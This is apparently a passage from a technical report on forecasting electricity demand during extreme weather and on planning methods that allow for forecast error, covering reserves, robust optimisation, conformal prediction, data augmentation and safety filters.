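Smith and Kimmel put PJM's average forecast error for January 2026 at 1.73% over all hours and 1.87% at the daily peaks, even though the month included Winter Storm Fern. The worst daily peak error in the same report was 7.65%, about four times the average. For November 2025, a calmer month, RTO Insider's *load forecast error* (2026) gives an average peak error of 1.17%, only 0.7 percentage points below January's.

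Smith and Kimmel list four January days on which the peak error exceeded 3%. The forecast was 3.56% too low on 12 January, and too high by 4.07% on 20 January, 7.65% on 27 January and 5.41% on 28 January. If the monthly figure is a simple average of the 31 daily errors, ignoring their signs, these four days account for more than a third of it, and the errors on the other 27 days averaged about 1.4%. Doubling the 27 January error to 15.3% would have raised the monthly average only to 2.1%.

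Measuring forecast errors without their signs also hides whether a forecast was too low or too high, and the consequences can differ. PJM's demand forecast for 24 December 2022 was 7.2% too low, on a day when the grid came close to blackouts. Its forecast for 27 January 2026 was too high by a similar percentage, and the main result was a larger bill.

### Comparing forecasts by the reserve they require

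Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, compare neural-network forecasts of California's electricity demand by the reserve an operator would need to hold against them. For each forecast ŷ and actual demand y, they calculate the shortfall

max(0, (y − ŷ)/ŷ)

and take its 99.5th percentile. If the result is 12%, a reserve of 12% on top of the forecast covers demand in all but one case in 200. Over every hour of a year, that would leave about 44 hours uncovered, and they could all fall in the same heatwave.

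The table shows some of the results for forecasts 24 hours ahead. In quantile training, the model learns a low, a middle and a high value for demand, with extra weight on the low and high values. The version with limits adds a penalty if the middle value is too high on average or too often.

| Model and training | Average error | Reserve required | Average bias | Forecasts too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
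| S-Mamba, quantile with limits | 3.86% | 12.75% | +508 MW | 69% |
| Mamba-ProbTSF, quantile with limits | 3.84% | 17.45% | −326 MW | 36% |
| iTransformer, squared error | 9.34% | 28.70% | +109 MW | 49% |
| iTransformer, quantile | 10.08% | 13.83% | +1,862 MW | 79% |
| iTransformer, quantile with limits | 5.04% | 15.18% | +456 MW | 62% |
| PowerMamba, quantile with limits | 9.01% | 7.42% | +2,027 MW | 94% |

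S-Mamba and Mamba-ProbTSF have almost the same average error, but a forecast of 30,000 MW would require reserves of 3,825 MW with S-Mamba and 5,235 MW with Mamba-ProbTSF. This 1,410 MW gap is partly misleading because more than half of it could come from bias. S-Mamba's forecasts tend to be too high and Mamba-ProbTSF's too low, and their biases differ by 834 MW.

Hong and Lee call this problem "fake safety". If a modeller adds 2,000 MW to every forecast, the reserve requirement falls by about 2,000 MW, but the operator still commits the same total capacity. Quantile training halved iTransformer's reserve requirement largely by raising its forecasts. PowerMamba has the lowest requirement in the table because nearly all its forecasts are too high, despite a penalty designed to prevent that. The reserve requirement is therefore useful only when reported with the forecast bias.

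Hong and Lee found that the average error was only 3.4% higher above 30 °C than at lower temperatures, but the chance of a very large error rose at extreme temperatures. Their data cover two years, so their reserve figures can't be used to work out how much reserve a hotter summer would require. They work for the company Gramm AI and have not tested the models in live operation.

### How little a clean record proves

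An operator might point out that its system has never failed. Let p be the chance of a failure in any one winter. If winters are independent, the chance of n winters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten winters without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of failure in a given winter is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. Ten winters are therefore too few to rule out a failure rate of one winter in four at that confidence level, though the bound is not an estimate of the actual rate. The bound is still almost 10% after 30 winters without a failure, and falls below 1% only after 299.

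Counting days instead of winters doesn't help. Ten winters of 90 days give 900 clean days and a bound of 0.33% per day, which adds up to the same 26% over a 90-day winter.

The record for storms is even shorter. PJM's *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024) reports that the load forecast error stayed within the operator's 3% threshold during a January storm in which load peaked at 134,777 MW. With only one storm as evidence, the upper bound on the chance of exceeding the threshold in the next storm is 95%, at 95% confidence. PJM's forecast error did exceed the threshold two years later, in Winter Storm Fern.

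Distribution shift invalidates even this weak bound, because the formula assumes p is the same every winter, including the next one. New data centres or more electric heating can change p. If only the last two of the ten winters resemble today's grid, the bound rises from 26% to 78%. Retraining also changes the forecast, so the clean winters of an old version are weak evidence about its replacement. And if all ten winters were mild, they did not test the system in the conditions the operator is worried about.

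### Holding out the extreme days

An operator can learn more from the extremes it has already seen by leaving them out of training. It might train the model without any day below 10 °F (−12 °C), then test the model on those days. A random split is a much easier test. If one day in five goes into the test set, the model will usually have trained on other days from the same cold spell.

The operator should choose test days by something it knew in advance, such as the forecast temperature, rather than by how high demand turned out to be. Testing only on days when demand was high can favour a model that forecasts too high on average, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose demand on very cold days is 120 or 140 GW with equal probability, and nobody can tell which beforehand. The best forecast of average demand is 130 GW. On days that reach 140 GW, this forecast is 10 GW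 too low, while a model that always predicts 140 GW is exactly right. A test on those days alone would favour the second model, although it is 20 GW too high on the other half of very cold days.

The clearest hold-out test comes from weather research, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. The researchers retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, another had no Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and others lacked those cyclones in only one ocean basin. In a later account, they say they tested the versions on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest, from 2018 to 2023.

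All versions forecast global weather about equally well, so the usual average score did not reveal the missing storms. But the model could not forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data, according to envfluids, the website of Sun's research group. It showed promise in forecasting strong storms in one region after learning from them in another.

A hold-out test shows how well a model extrapolates to the most extreme events on record, but not beyond them. The tested model is also weaker than the one in use, which will have trained on the extreme days as well. The test covers only the kind of extreme that the tester thought to remove. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, forecast cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but worse when a storm turned suddenly.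 Holding out storms by wind speed would not test for that weakness.

### AI weather models and broken records

Electricity demand forecasts start from weather forecasts, so it matters whether newer AI weather models share FourCastNet's limits. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the main high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the new record.

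Several replies argue that the forecaster's dilemma affected this comparison. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error or a similar measure, so they predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes. ECMWF's model instead simulates one possible course of the weather. On days chosen because they broke a record, even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model using several scores. The physics-based model tended to do better when only record-breaking cases counted, and the AI models generally did better when the score also penalised false alarms. Neither approach is neutral, because the AI models mostly erred by missing records and the physics-based model by predicting records that didn't happen. One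 of the scores that favoured the AI models penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

Forecasts that give probabilities allow a fairer comparison. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that together show the range of possible outcomes for the same period. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles for land areas in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had forecast, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. For the AI model WeatherNext 2, the share was 9% to 17%.

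These shares also count only days when a record was broken, so an ensemble could improve them by predicting too many records. A standard statistical correction of ECMWF's ensemble cut its misses to between 9% and 16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2. But in forecasts three days ahead, the corrected ensemble implied almost 40% more records than occurred, while WeatherNext 2 was within about 3% of the actual number. WeatherNext 2 therefore still does better when false alarms are counted.

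Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles two to ten days ahead. They measured the depth of each new record, meaning how far it exceeded the old one in units of local variability. If the old record was 40 °C, that month's maximum typically varies by 2 °C from year to year, and the new record is 43 °C, the depth is 1.5. The AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble for heat and cold at almost every depth, and for heat their lead grew with depth. For wind, which affects wind farms' output, their lead shrank with depth.

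Wessel and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many deep ones. The two studies used different reconstructions of the actual weather as their main reference, which may explain part of the difference. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that changing only the reference can reverse the ranking of models.

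These results are compatible with Sun's experiment. London's temperature on 19 July 2022 was higher than any member of ECMWF's ensemble had forecast three and a half days earlier, but an AI model's global training data included hotter days elsewhere. A local record may therefore be within the range of the training data. Sun's model was trained on no cyclone above Category 2, so a Category 5 cyclone was outside that range. The new comparisons also cover only 2022, and one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

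Cyclone forecasts have improved as well, though not evenly. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI model FGN located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble did, although the winds it forecast were too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained partly on a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, it forecast track, strength and size as accurately as leading models did at least a day later. It can also produce 1,000 ensemble members instead of the usual 50. If an outcome has a 1 in 200 chance and the model gives it the right probability, it would appear in at least one of 50 members only 22% of the time, but in at least one of 1,000 more than 99% of the time.

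Better weather forecasts would have helped PJM during Winter Storm Fern, when the temperature forecast was too cold, but they don't solve the problem of extrapolating demand. PJM fits its models to demand in its own territory, so they can't learn from extreme heat in Spain as a global weather model can.

### Extreme-value models

Extreme-value models estimate how often errors larger than any in the record will occur. The modeller picks a high threshold u, keeps only the errors above it and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them. The chance that an error Y above u exceeds it by more than z is

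P(Y > u + z | Y > u) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the excess, and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, errors have a fixed maximum. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−z/σ). If ξ is positive, very large errors are more common than when ξ is zero.

Suppose an operator's peak forecast is more than 3% too low four times a year, and σ is 1.5 percentage points. The operator wants to know how often the forecast will be more than 9% too low, so z is 6 percentage points.

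| Shape ξ | Share of errors above 3% that are also above 9% | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.03% | Once in 780 years |
| 0 | 1.8% | Once in 14 years |
| 0.2 | 5.3% | Once in 5 years |

Ten years of data would give the operator about 40 errors above 3%. The standard error of ξ would then be about 0.16, too large to distinguish reliably between the three rows. A lower threshold would supply more errors, but the formula is an approximation that holds only far out in the tail, so ordinary errors could distort the fit.

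The method also assumes that the errors are independent and come from a distribution that does not change. Three bad days in one storm should therefore count as one event, which leaves even less data. If most past errors came from temperature forecasts, the fitted tail can't be used to predict what will happen when schools close or a software upgrade subtracts the effect of a holiday twice. Operators also can't simply rank models by how well they predict ξ, because suitable scores for such quantities often do not exist, as Biegert and colleagues note.

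### Stress scenarios

In a stress test, the operator invents an event and runs the whole system on it, from forecast to schedule. For example, PJM could combine the cold of Winter Storm Elliott with an ordinary working day and assume that a quarter of its plants fail. The test measures the power shortfall in megawatts rather than the forecast error. Traffic operators can run the same kind of test by making detectors fail in a simulation.

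Stress tests are particularly good at exposing faulty rules. CAISO's software left exports in the schedule that the available supply could not support. Testing it on a case with more demand than supply, even without a record heatwave, would probably have revealed this fault years before the blackouts of August 2020.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) describe a way to create physically plausible scenarios of extreme weather. They start with a real storm and use a weather model to calculate which small changes to its starting conditions would push it towards a chosen outcome, so the scenario's reliability depends on the model's. In their main example, Hurricane Fiona, which actually moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, instead follows a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and hit the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure falls more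 than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, which indicates a more intense storm. They found similar scenarios for four other hurricanes.

In *Assessing Power System and Market Volatility During Heat Waves Using Probabilistic AI*, Brown, Yu and colleagues simulated the western US grid during the heatwave of 5 September 2024 to trace how uncertainty in the weather affects electricity prices. They ran the weather model Pangu-Weather from slightly different starting conditions to produce an ensemble of forecasts, each taking less than two minutes. A neural network predicted electricity demand from each forecast, other models estimated solar and wind output, and an optimiser then chose which plants to run on a simplified grid with 14,606 connection points.

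Peak temperatures varied between ensemble members by up to 6 °F (about 3 °C) in either direction in some places. Demand across the grid varied by nearly 3 GW and potential wind output by up to 4 GW. Prices varied by as much as 70% in one area and by less than 20% in others. Members with high demand also tended to have little wind, so a test of the demand forecast alone would miss the combined effects.

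These figures measure the spread between forecasts, not their error against what happened that day. The true uncertainty could be larger, because the same demand model produces every forecast. If that model underestimates air conditioning use in extreme heat, all the forecasts will be too low. Brown and colleagues also trained the model only on California data and extended its forecasts to the rest of the western grid.

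Stress tests do not show how likely an event is. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* quotes researchers who argue that a gray swan prediction is useful in practice only if it includes a probability. A stress test can reveal software faults without one, but an operator deciding how much to spend on protection needs some idea of the odds. Test scenarios also depend on what planners can imagine. England's planners, for example, had prepared for influenza rather than COVID-19.

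### Replaying past emergencies

Replaying a real emergency avoids some of this guesswork. The operator trains the current model only on data from before the event and gives it the information available at each deadline. The optimiser then produces a schedule, and a simulator runs it against the actual demand and plant failures.

The most important choice in replaying a past event is which information to give the system. A replay of 27 January 2026 that uses measured temperatures removes the 6 °F weather forecast error that contributed to PJM's high demand forecast. PJM also found that weather forecasts were too cold throughout that week, even a day ahead. Measured temperatures are suitable for testing the demand model alone, but a test of the whole system must use the archived weather forecasts and leave out the school closures announced after PJM's deadline. Running both versions shows how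 much of the error in the demand forecast came from the weather forecast.

A replay can't show exactly what would have happened under a different schedule. With a better forecast for Winter Storm Elliott, PJM might have started or kept available about 4,700 MW of additional plants. If those plants had failed at the same 24% rate as the rest, about 3,600 MW would have run. They might also have used gas that other plants needed, and the historical record doesn't include that effect. Records from emergencies can also be incomplete. In Texas in 2021, for example, blackouts held measured demand below what customers wanted.

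Replays also lose their value as tests once engineers use them to improve the system. A team that adjusts its model until it handles Elliott has in effect added Elliott to the training data. Even if the model passes replays of three storms the team did not use for adjustments, the earlier formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance that it fails the next one.

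## Scheduling methods that allow for forecast error

Testing can show how wrong a forecast might be, but an operator must still choose a plan before knowing the actual error. The simplest protection is a reserve of spare capacity or stock. Researchers have also built allowances for error into the optimiser, the training of the forecasting model and a final check on each action. Grid operators document their reserves in detail, but studies of these other methods mostly use synthetic or past data. Some operators may use such methods without publishing results.

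### Reserves and the price of protection

A reserve covers any forecast error smaller than the reserve, whatever the cause. During Winter Storm Elliott, ERCOT's reserves covered the demand above its forecasts, but PJM lost most of its margin because the cold that raised demand also stopped power plants.

Suppose a grid holds 20 GW of reserve to cover demand forecast errors and unexpected plant failures. Both are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 3 GW and 5 GW. If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 5.8 GW and exceeds the reserve about 0.03% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 8 GW and the chance is 0.6%, about 20 times as high. A reserve is therefore more useful if the expected emergency is unlikely to disable it, as with a power plant that stores fuel on site or a second supply depot across the river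 from the first.

Reserves also cost money when nothing goes wrong. In the earlier stock example, each missing box costs 9 and each leftover box costs 1. The best stock is 112.8 boxes in ordinary periods, when demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and 132.8 in an emergency that raises the mean to 120. The table gives the average cost per period if the depot must choose its stock before knowing which kind of period is coming.

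| Stock | Ordinary period | Emergency | Emergency in which a shortage costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112.8 | 17.5 | 78.5 | 850 |
| 121.6 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 327 |
| 132.8 | 32.8 | 17.5 | 60 |

Stocking 132.8 instead of 112.8 costs 15.3 more in every ordinary period and saves 61 in every emergency. If emergencies fill a share p of all periods, the larger stock pays when

61 · p > 15.3 · (1 − p), so p > 20%.

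With weekly periods, that means more than ten weeks of emergency a year. If the penalty for a shortage in an emergency is 99 instead of 9, because patients may die, the saving rises to about 790 and the threshold falls to about 2%, or one week a year.

The depot can also choose a stock between 112.8 and 132.8 boxes. If exactly 20% of periods are emergencies, those two amounts each cost an average of about 29.8, while the best stock for that mixture, 121.6, costs 24.5. A depot that reliably learned of each emergency in time to order 20 more boxes would do better still, with an average cost of 17.5 in both kinds of period.

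The least certain number in the calculation is usually p. Three years without an emergency month are compatible with a rate as high as 8% a month, by the formula for clean records in the previous section, so the true rate could be above or below the 2% threshold.

The cost of a shortage is also hard to establish. Hong and Lee estimated the ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost from prices in California's electricity market. Some yearly averages were below 1, so the newsvendor rule would have set the plan below median demand. Market prices do not include the full harm of a blackout, so Hong and Lee multiply the ratio by a reliability premium of at least 1, which the operator chooses. With a price ratio of 0.8 and a premium of 10, the ratio becomes 8 and the operator should plan for the 89% quantile of demand. The premium is a policy judgement, but writing it down lets others challenge it.

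### Robust optimisation over a set of outcomes

Robust optimisation does not need p. The planner specifies a set U of outcomes to guard against, and the optimiser solves

min over w in S of max over y in U of c(w, y),

where w is again the plan, S the set of feasible plans and c the cost. Suppose the depot guards against any demand from 80 to 140. The best stock is 134, because a shortage of 6 boxes at the top of the range and a surplus of 54 at the bottom both cost 54. The guarantee is that the cost will not exceed 54 if demand is in the set. If demand reaches 150, the guarantee no longer applies and the cost is 144.

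How well this works therefore depends on the choice of U. For a simple average of well-behaved data, statisticians can prove how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth and make U that large. In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) call many machine-learning forecasts "wild", meaning they are often accurate but have no useful proven limit on their errors. For such forecasts, a U large enough to guarantee that it contains the truth would lead to plans that are far too cautious.

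They illustrated the problem with a purchasing task in which the costs of 50 items were uncertain. Each dataset had 5,000 generated cost scenarios, 4,000 of them for training. The plans with the best balance of average and worst-case cost came from very small sets that contained no training or test scenarios, since hardly any scenario is close to average in all 50 costs at once. The formal guarantee therefore covered none of the cases in which the plans had done well. Larger sets covered more scenarios, but beyond a fairly small size they raised both the average and the worst-case cost.

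The alternative is to compare a plan with the best robust plan at every possible size of error. Suppose the depot's forecast is 100 and actual demand may differ from it by up to r. A planner who knew r would stock 100 + 0.8r, at a cost of at most 1.8r. The new method considers how far each plan's worst-case cost exceeds 1.8r at each possible r, and chooses the plan whose largest excess is smallest. If r can be anything from 0 to 40, the method stocks 128.8.

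| Stock | Gap if the forecast is exact | Gap if demand may differ by 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (trusts the forecast) | 0 | 288 |
| 128.8 (smallest maximum gap) | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| 132 (robust for r = 40) | 32 | 0 |

The improvement over the ordinary robust plan is small in this example, though Kurtz and van Parys do not claim that it will always be small. In tests on normally distributed costs, most versions of the method had a better combination of average and worst-case cost than the alternatives. When the data contained rare, very large costs, several versions had higher worst-case costs than most of the alternatives. The method took about six seconds, while the others took about one second or less. It covers uncertain costs but not uncertain constraints, so it could allow for a road that might be slower, but not for one that a flood might close.

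They also warn that choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest can offer less protection than trusting the forecast. Regret counts a missed saving in a good outcome as heavily as an avoidable loss in a bad one, so this method may sacrifice protection for savings.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

A planner may be less worried about one extreme day than about a change in the whole pattern of demand. Distributionally robust optimisation guards against every distribution Q within a distance ε of the training distribution P:

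min over w in S of max over Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[c(w, Y)],

where E_Q is the average under Q. The guarantee is that the average cost will not exceed the value of this formula if the deployment distribution is within ε of P. Beyond that distance, it does not apply.

A common choice for W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in the days' demand that turns P into Q. Adding 20 boxes to every day gives a distance of 20. Adding 1,000 boxes to 2% of days also gives 20, although the emergency is very different. The version in the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues squares the changes, averages them, and takes the square root of the average. With this version, the first distance is still 20, but the second is about 141.

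This choice can decide whether the method offers any protection. With the unsquared distance and no upper limit on demand, the best stock in the depot example remains 112.8 for every value of ε, although the guaranteed average cost rises from 17.5 to 197.5 when ε is 20. The stock doesn't change because the worst distribution always moves a tiny share of days to enormous demand, where each further box demanded costs 9 however much the depot has in stock.

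The depot gets a more useful answer if it specifies the shift it is worried about. Suppose it considers only normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean between 100 and 120. The best stock is then 124.9, and the average cost is at most about 25 anywhere in that range. The depot doesn't need to estimate how often emergencies happen. But if the mean rises to 140, the average cost is about 139.

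A large ε can also make the data irrelevant. In an example by Kurtz and van Parys, a planner places a hub to minimise the average squared distance to customers. When ε is zero, the hub goes at the customers' average location. As ε grows, the hub moves towards the centre of the smallest circle around all possible locations, even if almost nobody lives there. A medical depot placed this way could be equally far from every village, with no patients nearby.

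Cheng and colleagues focus on constructing specific shifted distributions. A modeller can transform every past day by a rule T, such as T(y) = y + 20, and test plans on the result. A generative model (one trained to produce realistic new data) can learn more complex rules, which can produce stressed days in which demand at different places still moves together. The resulting plan accounts for plausible emergencies, but it can still fail in one that the rule does not produce.

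### Limits on loss in the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For a loss L and a level β = 95%, the usual formula is

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. It equals the loss that only 5% of cases exceed, plus the average amount by which those cases exceed it. An optimiser can minimise CVaR or keep it below a limit. The system operating in Sierra Leone minimises the average unmet need over many simulated values of need. If it minimised CVaR instead, it would average only over the worst of those values.

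Suppose the depot's shortage on the busiest 5% of days must average no more than 5 boxes. Under ordinary conditions, demand on those days averages 120.6 boxes, so a stock of 115.6 is enough. If mean demand rises to 120, demand on the busiest 5% of days averages 140.6, and the same stock leaves an average shortage of 25 boxes, five times the limit.

CVaR protects against one kind of distribution shift, a change in how often past cases occur. The 95% CVaR equals the highest average loss that such a change can produce if no case becomes more than 20 times as common. If one in 200 days in the depot's records is a storm day, the limit of 5 boxes still holds for the overall average when storm days become as common as one in ten. The limit doesn't account for a flood that is missing from the records, because its recorded frequency is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 20.

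Raising β puts more emphasis on extremes but leaves fewer days of data to estimate from. Three years of daily records contain about 55 days in the worst 5% but only about 11 in the worst 1%. At the 99.9% level, only about one day is left, so the depot would in effect be planning for a repeat of the worst day in its records.

### Conformal prediction

The size of an uncertainty set can also come from the forecast's own past errors. This is the idea of conformal prediction. In the split version, the modeller fits the forecast to one part of the records and measures its errors on n other days. For a range that should miss at most a share α of outcomes, the margin on each side is the error with rank

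⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 days and α = 10%, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 14 boxes and the forecast is 300, the range runs from 286 to 314.

If tomorrow is like the other 99 days, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest error is at least 90%. This guarantee holds for any forecasting model, although a poor model produces a wider range.

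The argument requires the days to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Drift breaks this condition, and so does an emergency that makes tomorrow unlike the days used to set the margin. Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all days. If one day in twenty has a storm, a range that covers 95% of ordinary days and no storm days still reaches 90% overall.

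*Smart Surrogate Losses for Contextual Stochastic Linear Optimization with Robust Constraints* (Im, Benslimane and Grigas, 2025) uses such ranges for uncertain constraints. Its optimiser accepts only plans that satisfy the constraints for every value in the range. If the depot must meet demand and the range is 286 to 314 boxes, it sends at least 314. The plan can still fall short if demand exceeds 314.

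They also train a forecast of costs to suit these plans, leaving out records in which the true constraint value fell outside the range. Like dropping the months with stock-outs in Sierra Leone, this leaves an unrepresentative sample, so they give more weight to records with inputs that have become too rare. This correction assumes that costs and constraint values are independent once the inputs are known. A flood that raises both the need for salts and the cost of delivery would violate this assumption unless the inputs showed the flood. The correction improved results in some cases in tests on generated data for a packing problem and an alloy-production problem.

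### Adjusting the range as misses occur

An adaptive version of conformal prediction drops the requirement that days be exchangeable. After each day, it updates the share of misses that it aims for:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)).

Here α is the long-run target, α(t) is the setting for day t, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the setting by 0.045, which widens the next range. A day without a miss raises it by 0.005, which narrows the range slightly, so it takes nine such days to offset one miss.

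The setting can never move far outside the interval from 0 to 1, because at 0 or below the range includes every possible outcome and a miss is impossible. Over a long period, the upward and downward steps must therefore nearly cancel, which happens only if about 10% of days are misses. This holds for any sequence of days, including one with abrupt shifts. The guarantee is loose over a single year. With these values and a starting setting of 0.10, the number of misses can be anywhere from 18 to 55.

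The method controls the share of misses but not when they happen. With daily forecasts, an operator could report 90% coverage for the year even if all of the roughly 36 misses fell during storms, when it needed the range. The method also counts a miss by one box the same as a miss by 600 boxes.

The update can make the first day of an emergency worse. After ten quiet days, the setting has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, so the range is narrower than usual when the storm arrives. The range widens only after the first miss, which may be too late to start slow plants. If the setting starts at 0.10, three misses in a row bring it below zero, and the range then includes every possible demand. No optimiser can plan for that, so the operator has to cap the range, and the guarantee on misses no longer holds.

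### Training a forecast to be cautious

Some researchers make the forecast itself cautious. The California comparison of models showed that such a forecast can look safer simply because it is higher.

The main penalty that Hong and Lee use to prevent this is

λ · max(0, b − b_max),

where b is the average amount by which the middle forecast is too high, b_max is the amount the operator will accept, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They add a similar penalty for forecasting too high too often. These penalties reduced the problem in one model and made it much worse in another, so the formula alone is not enough. An operator can make a simple check by adding a constant to the old forecast until its average is as high as the new one's. If the new forecast doesn't need a smaller reserve than this, the cautious training has added nothing useful.

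Decision-focused learning trains a forecast on the regret of past plans. Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2023) point out in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* that the best plan for a particular day in the records may not be the best for similar days in general. Suppose several roads take the same time on average, but the time on one varies far more than on the others. That road will most often be the fastest, so training concentrates on it even though it is no better. One of their remedies replaces each day's recorded value, such as a travel time, with an average over similar days. In tests on three experimental problems, three remedies generally reduced regret on data held out of training.

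The inputs can be wrong too, as when the temperature forecast for Winter Storm Fern was too cold. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) trains a linear forecasting model to produce good decisions even if each input is off by the worst amount within a set limit. Its examples of wrong inputs include faulty sensor readings, recording errors and outdated data about who is vulnerable in relief operations. The method improved decisions in simulations of flows through a network. As with any robust method, the planner must choose the limit, and the method does not protect against weather forecast errors beyond it. It also assumes that the relation between inputs and costs is linear, which is doubtful in extreme cold.

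### Adding extreme days to the training data

Data augmentation tries to fill the gap in the records, instead of planning around it, by adding artificial examples of rare conditions to the training data. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation for the electricity industry, proposes this in its *Load Forecasting Initiative*. EPRI uses Winter Storm Elliott as its motivating example but expects the method to work for heatwaves and wildfires as well. The programme was due to run for 24 months until the end of 2025, according to Sharp (2024) in *A Summary of the ESIG Weather Inputs Task Force Report*.

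Demand on an artificial cold day has to be estimated because it was never measured. In the earlier example, a decision tree with no data below 10 °F (−12 °C) predicted at most 120 GW for a morning at 0 °F, when actual demand might be 135 GW. If the modeller copies some cold mornings, lowers their temperature to 0 °F and sets their demand to 128 GW by extending the straight-line trend, the tree can predict 128 GW, and its error falls from 15 GW to 7 GW. The artificial days don't improve a straight-line model, because it already predicted 128 GW.

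The artificial data are therefore only as good as the assumption behind them. A modeller might get a better figure from a physical model of how buildings lose heat, from a colder region with similar homes, or from older cold days in the same region, adjusted for changes in how people use electricity. EPRI has studied such changes in 75 US grid areas by fitting separate models to each year from 2000 to 2023. Adjusting for them might have let PJM use the cold days of 2014 and 2015 in the models it ran during Elliott.

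EPRI (2024) also listed using several models as a priority for extreme events, either by combining them or by tuning some for particular situations. EPRI's public summary does not state how much augmentation reduces forecast errors. A fair test would need real extreme days that were not used to create the artificial ones. Otherwise, the modeller would only be checking that the forecasting model had learned the assumption behind the artificial days.

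### Filters for unsafe actions

A learned traffic controller chooses an action directly, without an optimiser to enforce constraints. A filter can check its choice and replace a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one:

w_safe = the v in S with the smallest ‖v − w‖²,

where w is the proposed action and S the set of permitted ones. Suppose a controller proposes 70 seconds of green for the main road and 20 for the side road. Pedestrians crossing the main road need the side road's green to last at least 25 seconds, and the two must add up to 90. The nearest permitted choice is 65 and 25. If the proposal already satisfies the rules, the filter leaves it unchanged.

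A filter around a learned signal controller guarantees that every action obeys the written rules, even if the controller proposes something absurd in traffic it wasn't trained on. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the training data. SCOOT and SCATS, which run on real streets, have a simpler form of this protection because they limit how far signal timings may change in one step. Filters around learned controllers have less of a track record because cities have hardly deployed such controllers.

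A filter fails if S is wrong. If the map still lists a flooded road as open, a truck route along it passes the filter. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the filter its own source of data, such as police reports of closures, so that one fault does not affect both the controller and the filter.

A series of actions can also leave no good options even when each action is permitted. Suppose a pumped-storage reservoir holds 10 gigawatt-hours, and the only rule is to release no more than 2 in any hour. If the operator releases the maximum for five hours in the evening, nothing is left for the morning peak. The rules need to account for later demand, for example by requiring the reservoir to keep 6 gigawatt-hours until the morning.

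The nearest permitted action isn't always the best one. In the Indian battery example, lowering price forecasts to the legal cap was such a correction, and it led to a bad decision. In an emergency, a filter may have no permitted action to return, as when California's demand and exports together exceeded supply. Its designers must therefore decide in advance which rule to relax.

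## Monitoring, fallback and human approval in operation

A filter can block a forbidden action, but it doesn't warn anyone that the forecast behind the action is wrong. Operators therefore also use other safeguards, from the first trial of a new model to the inquiry after a failure. The table lists them roughly in the order they are used. Having a safeguard is not evidence that it has prevented harm, so the last column gives what is known about its effect.

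| Safeguard | Trigger | Who acts | Documented use | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial against the old system | A new model | Forecasting staff | PJM's forecast of power exchanged with neighbours | Accurate in tests, never used |
| Staged release | A successful trial | The operator or agency | Green Light in Boston | City reversed about a third of changes |
| Several forecasts | Wide disagreement | Forecasting staff | PJM, December 2022 | Combined forecast still about 7% too low |
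| Drift alarm | Errors or data outside a set limit | Staff who maintain the model | PJM's monitoring of market bids | Staff could not act on the results |
| Limit on outputs | Conflicting green lights | Monitor in the roadside cabinet | US traffic signals | Stops conflicting greens, ignores bad timing |
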